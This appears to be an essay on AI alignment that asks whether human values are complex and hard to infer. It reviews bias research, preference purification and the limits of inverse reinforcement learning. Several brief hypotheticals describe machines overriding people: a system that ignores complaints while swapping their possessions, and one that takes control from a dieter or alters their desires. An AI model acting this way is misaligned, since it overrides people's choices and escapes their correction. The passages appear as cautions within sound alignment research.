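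They also infer that people were unaware of the persuasion, because participants rated both chatbots as equally likable and convincing. But those ratings don't show whether anyone noticed that one chatbot was trying to change their mind.

### Personal values over the years

Studies over much longer periods have mostly measured general values, often with Schwartz's scales. Taciano Milfont and colleagues (2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years, and Michele Vecchione and colleagues (2016) followed young Italian adults for eight. In both studies, people who cared more than their peers about a given value at the start generally still did at the end.

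Stability in this sense means that people keep the same rank relative to one another. If a war led everyone to rate security one point higher, their order would stay the same even though everyone's values had changed. Researchers therefore also look at average ratings, which do change, usually by modest amounts. Anat Bardi and colleagues found in 2009 that when a value became more important to someone, similar values tended to become more important too, and opposed values less important. Random answers would not produce this pattern, so at least some of the change is real.

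The comparison between value scales and moral judgments does not clearly show that people have stable values and apply them erratically, partly because a score on a value scale usually averages the answers to several questions. Suppose half the variation in each answer reflects a lasting attitude and half is noise. Answers to a single question on two occasions would then have a correlation of 0.5, but averages of four such questions would have a correlation of 0.8. The attitude is equally stable in both cases, but averaging removes some of the noise.

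Over shorter periods, people's responses to general moral statements are not much more stable than their verdicts on particular cases. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two studies of a questionnaire about moral principles such as fairness and loyalty. When people answered it twice, the correlations for its five scales ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.75 in the other. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.66 for people's average verdict on five dilemmas, which is within the combined range of the two questionnaire studies. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's result also counts against a simple division between stable principles and unstable verdicts, because the order of the cases changed which general principles philosophers endorsed.

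The kidney studies give the best evidence that stable values can produce inconsistent judgments. Suppose a person always gives each feature the same weight, but their judgment of each pair varies a little from day to day. They will choose the patient with the advantage about 99% of the time if that advantage is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the variation, and about 86% of the time if it is 1.1 times. One set of values and one level of noise would thus account for people's choices on both the easy and the hard pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' study.

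A person with much less settled values could give the same answers, however. In two of the three easy pairs, one patient was at least as good a candidate on every feature, so anyone who gave each feature some weight would choose that patient, even if they changed the weights every day. Agreement on those pairs shows that people consistently favour patients who would gain more years of life or have already waited longer, but not that they have a fixed view of how many extra years of life should outweigh a given number of years of waiting. Only the hard pairs test that, and people were less consistent on them.

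## Four readings of the evidence on bias

### From bias to complexity

Unstable answers make people's values hard to learn, but it is less clear that they show those values are complex. Muehlhauser and Helm drew both conclusions from the same evidence: people misreport their motives, their moral judgments depend on circumstances they don't notice, and their brains use several processes to value options.

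The findings about motives support only the claim that people's values are difficult to identify, since people can misreport even a simple motive. In one example, researchers showed the word "walk" to the right hemisphere of a patient whose two hemispheres could not communicate, and he got up and walked away. When they asked him why, he answered with his left hemisphere, which had not received the word, and said he wanted a drink from the fridge.

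Muehlhauser and Helm accepted that what people want might still be simple, and turned to neuroscience to rule this out. They cited evidence for a habitual process, which repeats whatever worked before, and a planning process, which works towards a goal. A commuter who sets off for her old office out of habit, then remembers the new address, has used both. The brain may also add up the values of an option's separate properties, and it often values things relative to a changing reference point, such as what the person already owns. These findings show that the brain's process for choosing is complicated, but such a process can still serve a simple want, such as the commuter's wish to get to work.

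The same chapter suggests that the planning process may contain a consistent "hidden" utility function that habits keep people from following reliably. If so, people could have simple values even if their choices are inconsistent.

Suppose, for example, that someone values a mug at exactly $20, but any number they have just seen pulls their stated price towards it, so that they state 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × anchor. They ask for $17 after seeing the number 10 and $41 after seeing 90. An interviewer could collect hundreds of different prices from this person and hardly ever hear $20. Yet the prices vary only because the anchors do. Two fixed numbers, 20 and 0.3, fully describe how this person prices the mug, and only the 20 describes what they value.

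Someone who knew the form of the rule could work out the value from two answers. The prices differ by $24 when the anchors differ by 80, so the anchor's weight is 0.3. Subtracting the anchor's share of $3 from $17 leaves $14, which is 0.7 of the value, so the value is $20. But this calculation assumes the rule is correct, which behaviour alone can't confirm.

The experiments on bias therefore support the claim that human values are hard to specify by asking people much better than the claim that they are complex. They would support complexity directly if each inconsistency came from a separate want. Whether it does depends on what a bias is. Different researchers regard biases as errors, sensible shortcuts, part of what people value, or signs that people had no settled preference.

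An experiment with mugs shows why they disagree. In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler randomly assigned students to two groups, as described in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016). One group said, for each of a range of amounts, whether they would rather have a mug or the money. The other group received a mug first and said whether they would sell it for each amount. Everyone could leave with either a mug or the same sums of money, but the median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Infante and colleagues point out that the gap seems irrational but doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

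### Errors that hide a real preference

Many economists treat such differences as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification". Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, want to help people choose as they would with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman recommended purifying preferences in a 2012 book, though only because he thinks undistorted preferences are good evidence of what benefits people.

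Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a statistical version for doctors. Before losing consciousness, a patient may have given inconsistent answers to a survey about medical risks. The doctor fits a model to those answers, with separate terms for distorted probabilities and for extra sensitivity to losses. The doctor then sets those terms to neutral values and acts on the preferences that remain. In the made-up case, the same method would set the anchor's weight to zero and leave the $20.

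This is plainly right in some cases. Energy companies often sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Hardly anyone would say these customers want to pay more for the same electricity. Cases of false belief are just as clear. Gertrude in *Hamlet* drinks poisoned wine because she wants wine and doesn't know it is poisoned.

Infante and colleagues accept the tariff case but deny that most biases are like it. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent on the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake, but no known rule converts these facts into a single correct choice. So he could reason perfectly,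 find that neither option is better overall, and take whichever is more prominent. If rationality required a fixed preference, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, so it would not be a preference Joe had all along.

This also casts doubt on Muehlhauser and Helm's hidden utility function. Some psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, a division similar to the one between habit and planning. Infante and colleagues note that deliberate thinking evolved later and seems mainly to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty. There is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

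B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's version relies less on hidden preferences. As Infante and colleagues describe it, a planner first respects only choices that stay the same when irrelevant conditions change. With either anchor, the person in the made-up case would keep the mug rather than take $10, and would take $50 rather than keep it. At $30 they would sell after seeing the number 10 but not after seeing 90, so the planner draws no conclusion at that price. The planner may also discard choices made while people's attention or reasoning was impaired. But even if it discarded every answer that followed the number 90, the remaining price would be $17 rather than $20.

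*The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification doesn't require a perfect reasoner inside each person. Purified preferences can be the preferences of whichever consistent version of the person differs least from the real one. But several versions may be equally close. To make the prices $17 and $41 agree, one could raise the lower, reduce the higher, or move both. Any common price from $17 to $41 requires changes totaling $24.

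If biases are errors, they are part of how people choose, not what they want, so they are not evidence for or against the complexity of human values. "Slightly wrong values" also has a clear meaning. For example, a machine that averaged the two prices would value the mug at $29, which is $9 too much. More data of the same kind would not help, because averaging many answers cancels random errors but not a bias. The average would stay at $29 as long as the anchors averaged 50.

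### Shortcuts for limited minds

The rule in the made-up case can also be good reasoning. Suppose the person is estimating what the mug is worth, and treats the number they have just seen as someone else's honest but less reliable estimate. The best combined estimate is a weighted average of the two. If the errors of the two estimates are independent, a weight of 0.7 on the person's own estimate and 0.3 on the other is right when the other's errors have about 2.3 times the variance. This is a sensible way to treat a shopkeeper's asking price, but not the person's social security number, which has no bearing on the mug's value.

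The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long defended rules of thumb. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed a more general theory, resource rationality, in which apparent irrationality often comes from making good use of limited time, memory and attention. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend this theory to AI researchers in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They point out that many everyday decisions are too hard for anyone to solve perfectly, so even a well-designed mind would have to use shortcuts.

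One of their examples is the tendency to give extreme events too much weight. Suppose a deal has a 99% chance of gaining $50 and a 1% chance of losing $10,000, so it loses about $50 on average. Someone who has time to imagine only three outcomes, and imagines them in proportion to their probability, will miss the disaster 97% of the time and accept. Someone who thinks of disasters more often than they occur overestimates the risk but will usually refuse, which is the better decision.

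The theory helps researchers learn what people want because it predicts which deviations to expect, so they don't need a complete list of biases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also treat decisions as better evidence of preferences when people thought longer before making them.

However, it is easy to justify almost any behaviour after the fact by pointing to the mental effort it saves. Some behaviour also persists when that effort is no longer needed. Two students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's study kept their inconsistent answers even after the experimenter had done the thinking for them and shown how those answers could lose them money. A shortcut that is good on average may still be a mistake in a particular case. The person's choice then differs from their preference, as it would if the bias were an ordinary error.

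Resource rationality therefore has similar implications for fragility. A system's values are slightly wrong if they differ a little from the goals that the shortcuts serve. The theory implies little about the complexity of human values. A few facts about human limits might explain a long list of biases, which would make human behaviour easier to describe. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the theory leaves largely open how to represent preferences, and most researchers who use it assume a utility function.

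### Biases that are part of what people value

Someone may ask more for a mug they own because they would dislike giving it up. Suppose having a mug is worth $3.12 to them and parting with one causes distress worth $4. They would then value the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling, exactly the two median prices from the experiment, and neither price would be a mistake. The economist Michael Bacharach argued more generally for seeing inconsistencies this way. In the cafeteria, Joe may see a choice between "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back". His choices are inconsistent only to a theorist who treats the cake at the front and the cake at the back as the same thing.

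Feelings about an outcome can also explain choices between gambles. In the Allais paradox, people choose between Gambles 1 and 2, then between Gambles 3 and 4.

| Gamble | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. No utility function over the prizes alone fits both preferences. If winning nothing has utility 0 and winning $500,000 has utility 1, preferring Gamble 1 requires the utility of $2,500,000 to be less than 1.1, and preferring Gamble 4 requires it to be more than 1.1.

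The contradiction disappears if regret counts as part of the outcome. Someone who gets nothing from Gamble 2 has given up a certain fortune, so suppose that outcome scores −2 instead of 0. If $2,500,000 scores 1.2, Gamble 2 scores 0.99, just below Gamble 1. Gamble 4 scores 0.12, just above Gamble 3 at 0.11.

At first, the statistician Leonard Savage made the usual choices, although they contradicted his own theory of rational choice. He then imagined the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets, where tickets 12 to 100 pay the same for both gambles in a pair. He concluded that only the first 11 tickets should matter. Those tickets pay the same in Gamble 1 as in Gamble 3, and the same in Gamble 2 as in Gamble 4. He still felt drawn to his first answers, but he treated them as an error. Someone who cares about regret could go through the same exercise and keep their first answers.

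This approach can excuse any bias. It would let us say that the students with high social security numbers really wanted to pay more for a keyboard, though few of them would have defended that wish. Even with the mugs, Infante and colleagues find it very hard to argue that being told one already owns a mug is a good reason to value it twice as highly. The students might also have overestimated how much they would mind losing a mug they had just received. To count a bias as a value, we need evidence beyond the choices, such as whether the person really feels the loss and thinks it should matter.

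Where this evidence exists, a bias makes human values more complex, because a full description has to include it. But it may not add much to the description. A single rule that losses count about 2.3 times as much as gains would account for the median prices for mugs and could apply to everything else people own. The description grows much longer only if each kind of loss, regret or temptation needs its own rule.

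Removing a bias could then also remove a value. A machine that treated the students' distress at selling as an error might take someone's mug and replace it with an object worth $5 to them. By its calculation, the person would be $1.88 better off, but if the distress is real, they would be $2.12 worse off. The loss is small, but the machine would repeat the exchange wherever it calculated a gain, and it would have no reason to stop when people complained.

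### Preferences made on the spot

Perhaps neither mug price is right, because the students had no definite value in mind until someone asked. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein developed this view, known as constructed preferences, after their experiments on bets. The psychologist Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that people improvise their beliefs and desires and have no hidden ones underneath. Alexey Turchin, an AI safety writer, argued in 2019 that "human values" don't exist as separate objects in the mind and are only a useful way to describe behaviour.

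Infante and colleagues argue for a more limited version. The best psychological theories explain why choices depend on context without mentioning a true preference. In one experiment, workers chose a free snack to receive at a set time a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Hunger draws attention to how filling a chocolate bar is, and this explains the choice. Saying that one distribution of attention reveals the worker's real preference and another distorts it adds nothing to the explanation.

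Hausman replied that some preferences are obvious from the rest of a person's life. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he really prefers fruit to cake. But Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, note that Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. He favours fruit when he looks at his waistline in the mirror, and cake when he is hungry in the cafeteria. If someone asks him which preference shows his true self, his answer may also depend on where he is.

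In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) accepts that people construct many of their preferences and rejects purified preferences as a standard for judging mistakes, but he stresses that construction has limits. A long-standing vegetarian is unlikely to suddenly order a steak, though her choice among unfamiliar vegetarian dishes might depend on the time of day or the menu's font. The experiments are consistent with this. Anchors moved prices but rarely changed which product people ranked higher, and judgments about kidney patients varied most when the patients were closely matched. Infante and colleagues claim only that there is no general reason to expect hidden preferences, not that people never have any.

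Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that preferences may come from separate standards, such as beauty, health or honesty. In their model, a person evaluates each option by these standards, weighs the results where possible, and then decides. The weighing depends on context, so preferences can change while the standards stay the same. It may also fail to produce a ranking. For example, someone might struggle to choose between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. If the two were exactly equal in value to them, an extra $10 a year in either would settle the choice. It probably wouldn't, which suggests that the person neither prefers one country nor finds them equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives every option a number, so any two options must be either ranked or equal.

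This account supports the complexity claim for reasons other than bias. Judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brings it closer. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with what the field already knows. A full description of such standards would be long even if everyone applied them consistently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models may already approximate many of these concepts. In Turchin's view, by contrast, there are no separate values that could be simple or complex. One could describe only the process that produces people's answers, including its sensitivity to menus and fonts.

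### Whether indeterminate values can be slightly wrong

A machine's goal can conflict with people's values even if those values are unsettled, because values can be indeterminate within limits. Suppose the prices someone gives for the mug range from $17 to $41, and nothing else about the person favours one price over another. A machine that values the mug at $30 then makes no error. One that values it at $45 is at least $4 too high, and one that would trade a person's life for a mug is wrong on any account. The classic examples of fragility, such as a universe of paperclips, lie far outside any range that a change of wording would produce.

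Indeterminacy may be more dangerous inside the range. Someone might prefer a universe full of happy beings when a question stresses joy, and an empty one when it stresses suffering. A system that strongly optimized for either answer would produce a future nearly worthless by the standard behind the other. If neither answer is a mistake, more careful measurement won't reveal which goal is correct. Developers would have to choose on other grounds, or build a system that avoids futures so extreme that the difference matters.

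A powerful system could also influence which preferences people construct. Hausman considers employers who enrol staff in a pension plan by default. Many employees have no fixed view about pensions and keep the default, so they may judge themselves better off whether the employer nudges them to save or not to save. The employer therefore can't choose a default just by aiming to make employees better off by their own judgment. An AI system with the same aim could satisfy it in many more ways, including ways people would reject if they considered them beforehand.

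Hausman proposes that policymakers rely instead on widely accepted rules of prudence, such as saving for old age. For AI, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each system follow norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on these norms. A system could break such a norm slightly or badly even if nobody had a complete ranking of outcomes.

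People's judgments about what makes a good assistant may also shift with the wording of a question. If a norm is public, people can at least see its wording, argue about it and change it later. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind many systems with different roles, while the fragility argument is about a system powerful enough to decide the whole future. Norms for an assistant would help with such a system only if it kept to its role when it no longer had to.

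## Whether behaviour alone can tell a bias from a value

Two answers were enough to recover the true value of $20 from the made-up mug prices, but only for someone who already knew the form of the bias. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that some assumption of this kind is always necessary. Even perfect predictions of what a person would do in every possible situation would not be enough to determine what the person wants.

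They model a person as two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, which represents what the person wants. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. The machine is given only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it. A pair fits if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces exactly the observed behaviour.

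### Five accounts of a dieter

Suppose a dieter orders only fruit in the weekly online shop but eats cake whenever there is some at the office. At least five explanations fit this behaviour.

| What the dieter wants | How the dieter chooses | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit from the shop and cake at the office | Always picks the best option | Bring cake to the office |
| Anything but fruit from the shop and cake at the office | Always picks the worst option | Swap the fruit and the cake for something else |
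| Nothing | Acts by rote | Nothing in particular |
| Health and, less strongly, the taste of cake | Yields to temptation when cake is in sight | Keep cake out of sight |
| Illness and, less strongly, to avoid the taste of cake | The reverse of yielding to temptation | Make the dieter ill |

Most people would say that the dieter values health but yields to temptation. Suppose that fruit scores 3 and cake scores 1, and that the planner picks the higher score after multiplying cake's score by 4 whenever cake is in sight. The dieter then chooses fruit in the online shop (3 against 1) and cake at the office (4 against 3). The account in which the dieter wants to be ill predicts the same choices. Fruit now scores −3 and cake −1, and the planner uses the same multiplier but picks the lower score. It therefore picks fruit in the shop (−3 against −1) and cake at the office (−4 against −3).

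Any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour anyway. The dieter's choices therefore also fit a person who wants only paperclips and is very bad at getting them.

If a person may be irrational, behaviour leaves their rewards ambiguous however long a machine observes them. Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some ambiguity even when the person is perfectly rational. Some of that ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every number in a reward function changes nothing that matters, and observing the person in enough different environments removes most of the rest.

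Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible loss as regret, the difference between the reward a machine obtains and the most it could have obtained. They apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward function. For example, suppose a machine must serve either cake or fruit, and rewards range from −1 to 1. A machine that always serves cake could lose 2, the largest possible amount. If it tosses a coin, it loses at most 1 on average, and no other policy guarantees a smaller loss. The theorem covers only the worst case and gives no probability for it.

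### Why simplicity does not help

Infinitely many theories also fit any set of scientific data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference, known as Occam's razor, is not enough to tell a bias from a value based on behaviour alone. They measure simplicity by description length.

Every account that fits the behaviour also describes it, because running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour. No account can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The account in which the dieter acts by rote needs only that description and a short instruction to ignore all rewards. If the shortest account of any kind takes a million bits and the extra instructions take 200, the rote account takes at most 1,000,200 bits. The accounts in which the dieter always picks the best or the worst option are almost as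 short, because their reward functions only have to mark whatever the dieter does as good or bad. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds very little length, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether the dieter wants to be healthy or ill.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. The rote account is still among the simplest if we count running time as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would not solve the problem either, because an account could meet that requirement by treating the dieter as acting by rote in some situations and choosing perfectly in the rest.

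Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible account is longer than the rote one. The sensible account has to specify how strong each bias is and explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect prices for chocolate more than prices for wine, while the rote account only has to reproduce the prices. If the sensible account were 100 bits longer, a machine that halved an account's probability for each extra bit would assign the rote account about 10^30 times the probability of the sensible one.

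This part of the argument is open to doubt, because if a brain really contains wants and a separate procedure for pursuing them, the shortest description of its behaviour may have the same structure. But the rote account could consist of that same description, with all of it labelled a planner, so length would still not settle which part to call a want.

The result also depends on the programming language used to measure length. Someone could design a language in which the dieter's true planner and reward function were the single character "0" and every rival pair took millions of characters. A program translating between that language and an ordinary one would be too long to ignore. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign take only a short program. This restriction is mild, because anyone designing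 a language to favour the true account would already have to know that account.

### What people assume about one another

The result is compatible with people having values that others can discover. People often agree about one another's weaknesses, as most would about the dieter's. Observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations can't account for this agreement, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share further assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a machine would need only a few of them.

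Asking the dieter doesn't avoid the problem, because saying "I wish I ate less cake" is also behaviour, and someone could say it by rote. It is evidence of what the dieter wants only if people usually tell the truth about what they want. That assumption is sensible, but observing behaviour can't establish it.

People's assumptions also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Developers who want a machine to judge irrationality as people do must therefore choose whose judgements it should follow.

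### Inferring preferences when the bias is known

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour. Its standard methods assume that people choose the best option, apart from random slips. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that also allows for false beliefs and one bias, hyperbolic discounting.

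A person with this bias divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, $100 today is worth $100 and $110 tomorrow is worth $55, so the person takes the $100. A month earlier, when the two payments were 30 and 31 days away, they were worth $3.23 and $3.44, so the person planned to wait for the larger one.

The program analyses the routes that imaginary people take to lunch on a small map. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop, and she eats doughnuts instead. The program infers that she either moves almost at random or failed to foresee the temptation. If she failed to foresee it, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them when she passed the shop. Beth goes to the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. She may have foreseen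 the temptation, but if her route passes a closed noodle shop, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

In another test, a walker ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. A program that didn't model the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts, while one that did gave a 59% probability to a preference for the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 27 also thought the walker preferred the café, a majority too small to show much. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 120 people who knew the walker had favoured the café before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. People without that background more often suggested a false belief or a plain preference, as did the program.

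These experiments test whether the program's assumptions match people's, and to some extent they do. The experiments can't test whether those assumptions are true, since the walkers were imaginary and had no real preferences. The program avoids the impossibility result because Evans and colleagues gave it only a few kinds of planner to consider, none of which tries to pick the worst option.

### Learning the bias from examples

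A list of biases may omit the one that explains a person's behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early, and still misses the deadline after several late nights, having underestimated the work. A machine whose list included only impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

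Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to learn the planner itself from 8,000 simulated examples of walkers in small mazes. They assumed that a walker plans the same way in similar mazes, which is not enough to escape the impossibility result, so they tried two additional assumptions. In one version, they gave the network the walkers' goals in 7,000 of the examples and had it infer the goals in the other 1,000. In the other, they gave it none of the goals but first trained it to imitate a perfect planner, on the assumption that the walkers were fairly competent.

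To score each method, the researchers computed how much true reward a perfect planner would obtain by pursuing the inferred goals. Averaged over 12 kinds of walker, the network that was given some goals achieved about 90% of the maximum, and the one that assumed competence achieved 86%. Networks with a fixed assumption did worse, achieving 80% when the assumption was random slips and 67% when it was perfect choices.

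When the researchers removed the assumption of competence, the score fell to 3%, but this version better predicted walkers' moves in new mazes. For walkers who chose perfectly, it predicted 72% of moves, compared with 64% for the version that assumed competence. It had learned a planner and a set of goals that together reproduced the behaviour well, but the goals were useless, as we would expect from the impossibility result.

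The advantage of learning the bias was smaller than the averages suggest. When walkers were systematically biased but made no random slips, an exact planning formula that ignored the bias scored 87% to 99%, compared with 81% to 92% for the network that knew some goals. The formula failed mainly when walkers made random slips, which could lower its score to 9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, a machine will need some knowledge of human biases as well as data.

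### When a bias reveals more

Irrational behaviour can reveal more about preferences than rational behaviour. A perfectly rational person always picks the better of two options, whether it is slightly better or far better. In the standard model of noisy choice, someone picks the better option 52% of the time if it is better by 0.1 units, and 88% of the time if it is better by 2 units. An observer who knows the model can therefore learn how strong the preference is from how often the person picks the worse option.

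Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that systematic biases can also help a machine infer preferences. In one driving simulation, a driver who planned far ahead merged into traffic the same way whatever speed they preferred, while a short-sighted driver merged normally if they cared little about speed but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot. With four possible sets of preferences, watching the far-sighted driver gave the machine almost no information about which set the driver had. Watching the most short-sighted driver gave it about one bit, enough to narrow four possibilities to two. In a separate test with small random environments, all but one of the simulated biases, at some strength, made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did.

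The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the machine treated biased people as rational apart from random slips, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person walks to the nearer of two prizes because they haven't considered the farther one, and the machine infers that the farther prize can't be much better. It was often good enough for the machine to assume the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. These results all come from simulations, partly because researchers can't check an inferred preference against a real person's true preference without first assuming how to find the true one.

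### How errors in the model carry over

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a model can be almost right about how someone acts in every situation and still lead to a reward function very far from the true one. But in their construction, the person departs from the model at exactly the actions the machine observes, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

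They also prove a more hopeful result under an extra condition. Roughly, the condition is that making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. If this holds, the average squared error in the reward function is at most proportional to the error in the model, so improving the model lowers the limit on how wrong the inferred values can be.

They tested this with 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. The machine's estimate of the pad's position became more accurate as the researchers changed its model of the player from a perfect pilot to an imitation of these people. This is encouraging, but the machine had to infer only one number. The theory also assumes that the behaviour fits only one reward function, which sets aside the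 problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a stricter test by asking which errors in the model of human choice still leave the machine with a reward function that has exactly the same best course of action as the true one. A model that assumes perfect choices passes only if it contains no error. The model of noisy choice can pass despite many errors, provided people choose the best action more often than any other. A dieter who values health but usually eats the cake doesn't meet that condition.

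All of the standard models misjudge what people value if they assume the wrong rate at which people discount the future. Suppose someone is indifferent between a dessert today and a health benefit in 20 years. If each year of delay reduces a reward's value by 5%, the benefit must be worth 2.8 desserts before discounting. At 10%, it must be worth 8.2. A machine that assumed 10% when the truth was 5% would overestimate the value of health almost threefold.

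In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the errors caused by misspecification and concluded that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors". They had earlier expected a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct results, but left that question for later work.

This is compatible with the more hopeful result of Hong and colleagues, because their guarantee becomes very weak when people look far ahead. Suppose someone chooses between two actions at each step, rewards range from −1 to 1, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 2%. If the machine assumes 1%, the formula guarantees only that the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model is at most 200. The divergence between a certain choice and a coin toss is only 0.7. The actual error may be much smaller, but the formula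 offers little reassurance about choices such as diet, whose effects take years to appear.

### Stated judgments and evidence from the brain

Developers can also ask people for judgments and try to model how they reach them. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, did this for choices between kidney patients. Their models simplify each feature of a patient, then combine the results. For example, someone may consider only whether a patient has dependants, not how many, and then count the features that favour each patient. The models predicted people's choices at least as accurately as earlier models.

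Cousins and colleagues state some of their normative assumptions, including that the order in which two patients appear should not affect the choice. Their models therefore can't treat an effect of order as part of what someone values. But other rules remain ambiguous, such as ignoring how many dependants a patient has. Someone who follows this rule may be saving effort, or may believe that a patient with one child has as strong a claim as a patient with four. Both explanations predict the same choices, but the rule is a shortcut only if the person is saving effort.

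Knowing how someone reaches a decision might help us choose between explanations that their behaviour can't separate. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win. If we could read the procedure in her brain, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards and bets when they are high, or from Bob's manner and bets when they are low.

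A variable in a computer program might be named "chance of winning", but brain activity has no labels, so a neuroscientist would have to establish which activity represents that chance. Even then, we would have to assume that someone who bets when they expect to win is trying to win. Hardly anyone would dispute this assumption, but it is still normative.

A machine that correctly separated the dieter's wants from the temptation would still need a way to deal with the temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine that simply maximizes a person's true reward function has a reason to take control from them whenever they choose badly. It might lock up the cake, or alter the dieter's brain so that cake no longer tempted them. If the machine were uncertain what the dieter wanted, it might even give them new desires that were easier to satisfy, as long as there was some small chance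 that this counted as success. The dieter may also care about making their own decisions, but Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not yet capture self-determination.

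## Whether reflection removes bias

Many writers on alignment want a machine to aim at values on reflection, meaning what a person would value with full information and after careful thought, rather than the preferences people reveal in experiments. If anchors and wording lose their influence once people notice them, unstable answers are less of a problem. The proposal depends on reflection removing such biases and leaving definite values.

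### Ideal advisors and extrapolated volition

Philosophers call one version of the idea an ideal-advisor theory. On this view, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of them would want for their actual self. An advisor who knew everything would not need an encyclopedia, but might still want the actual person to buy one. Such theories explain how people can be wrong about what to want, without supposing that value exists independently of anyone's attitudes.

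The best-known version of this idea in alignment is coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces it with Fred, who asks for box A because he guesses that it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, then makes up the reason that Steve must be stopped from hurting people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This goes further than correcting a false belief, because it gives one of Fred's attitudes priority over another.

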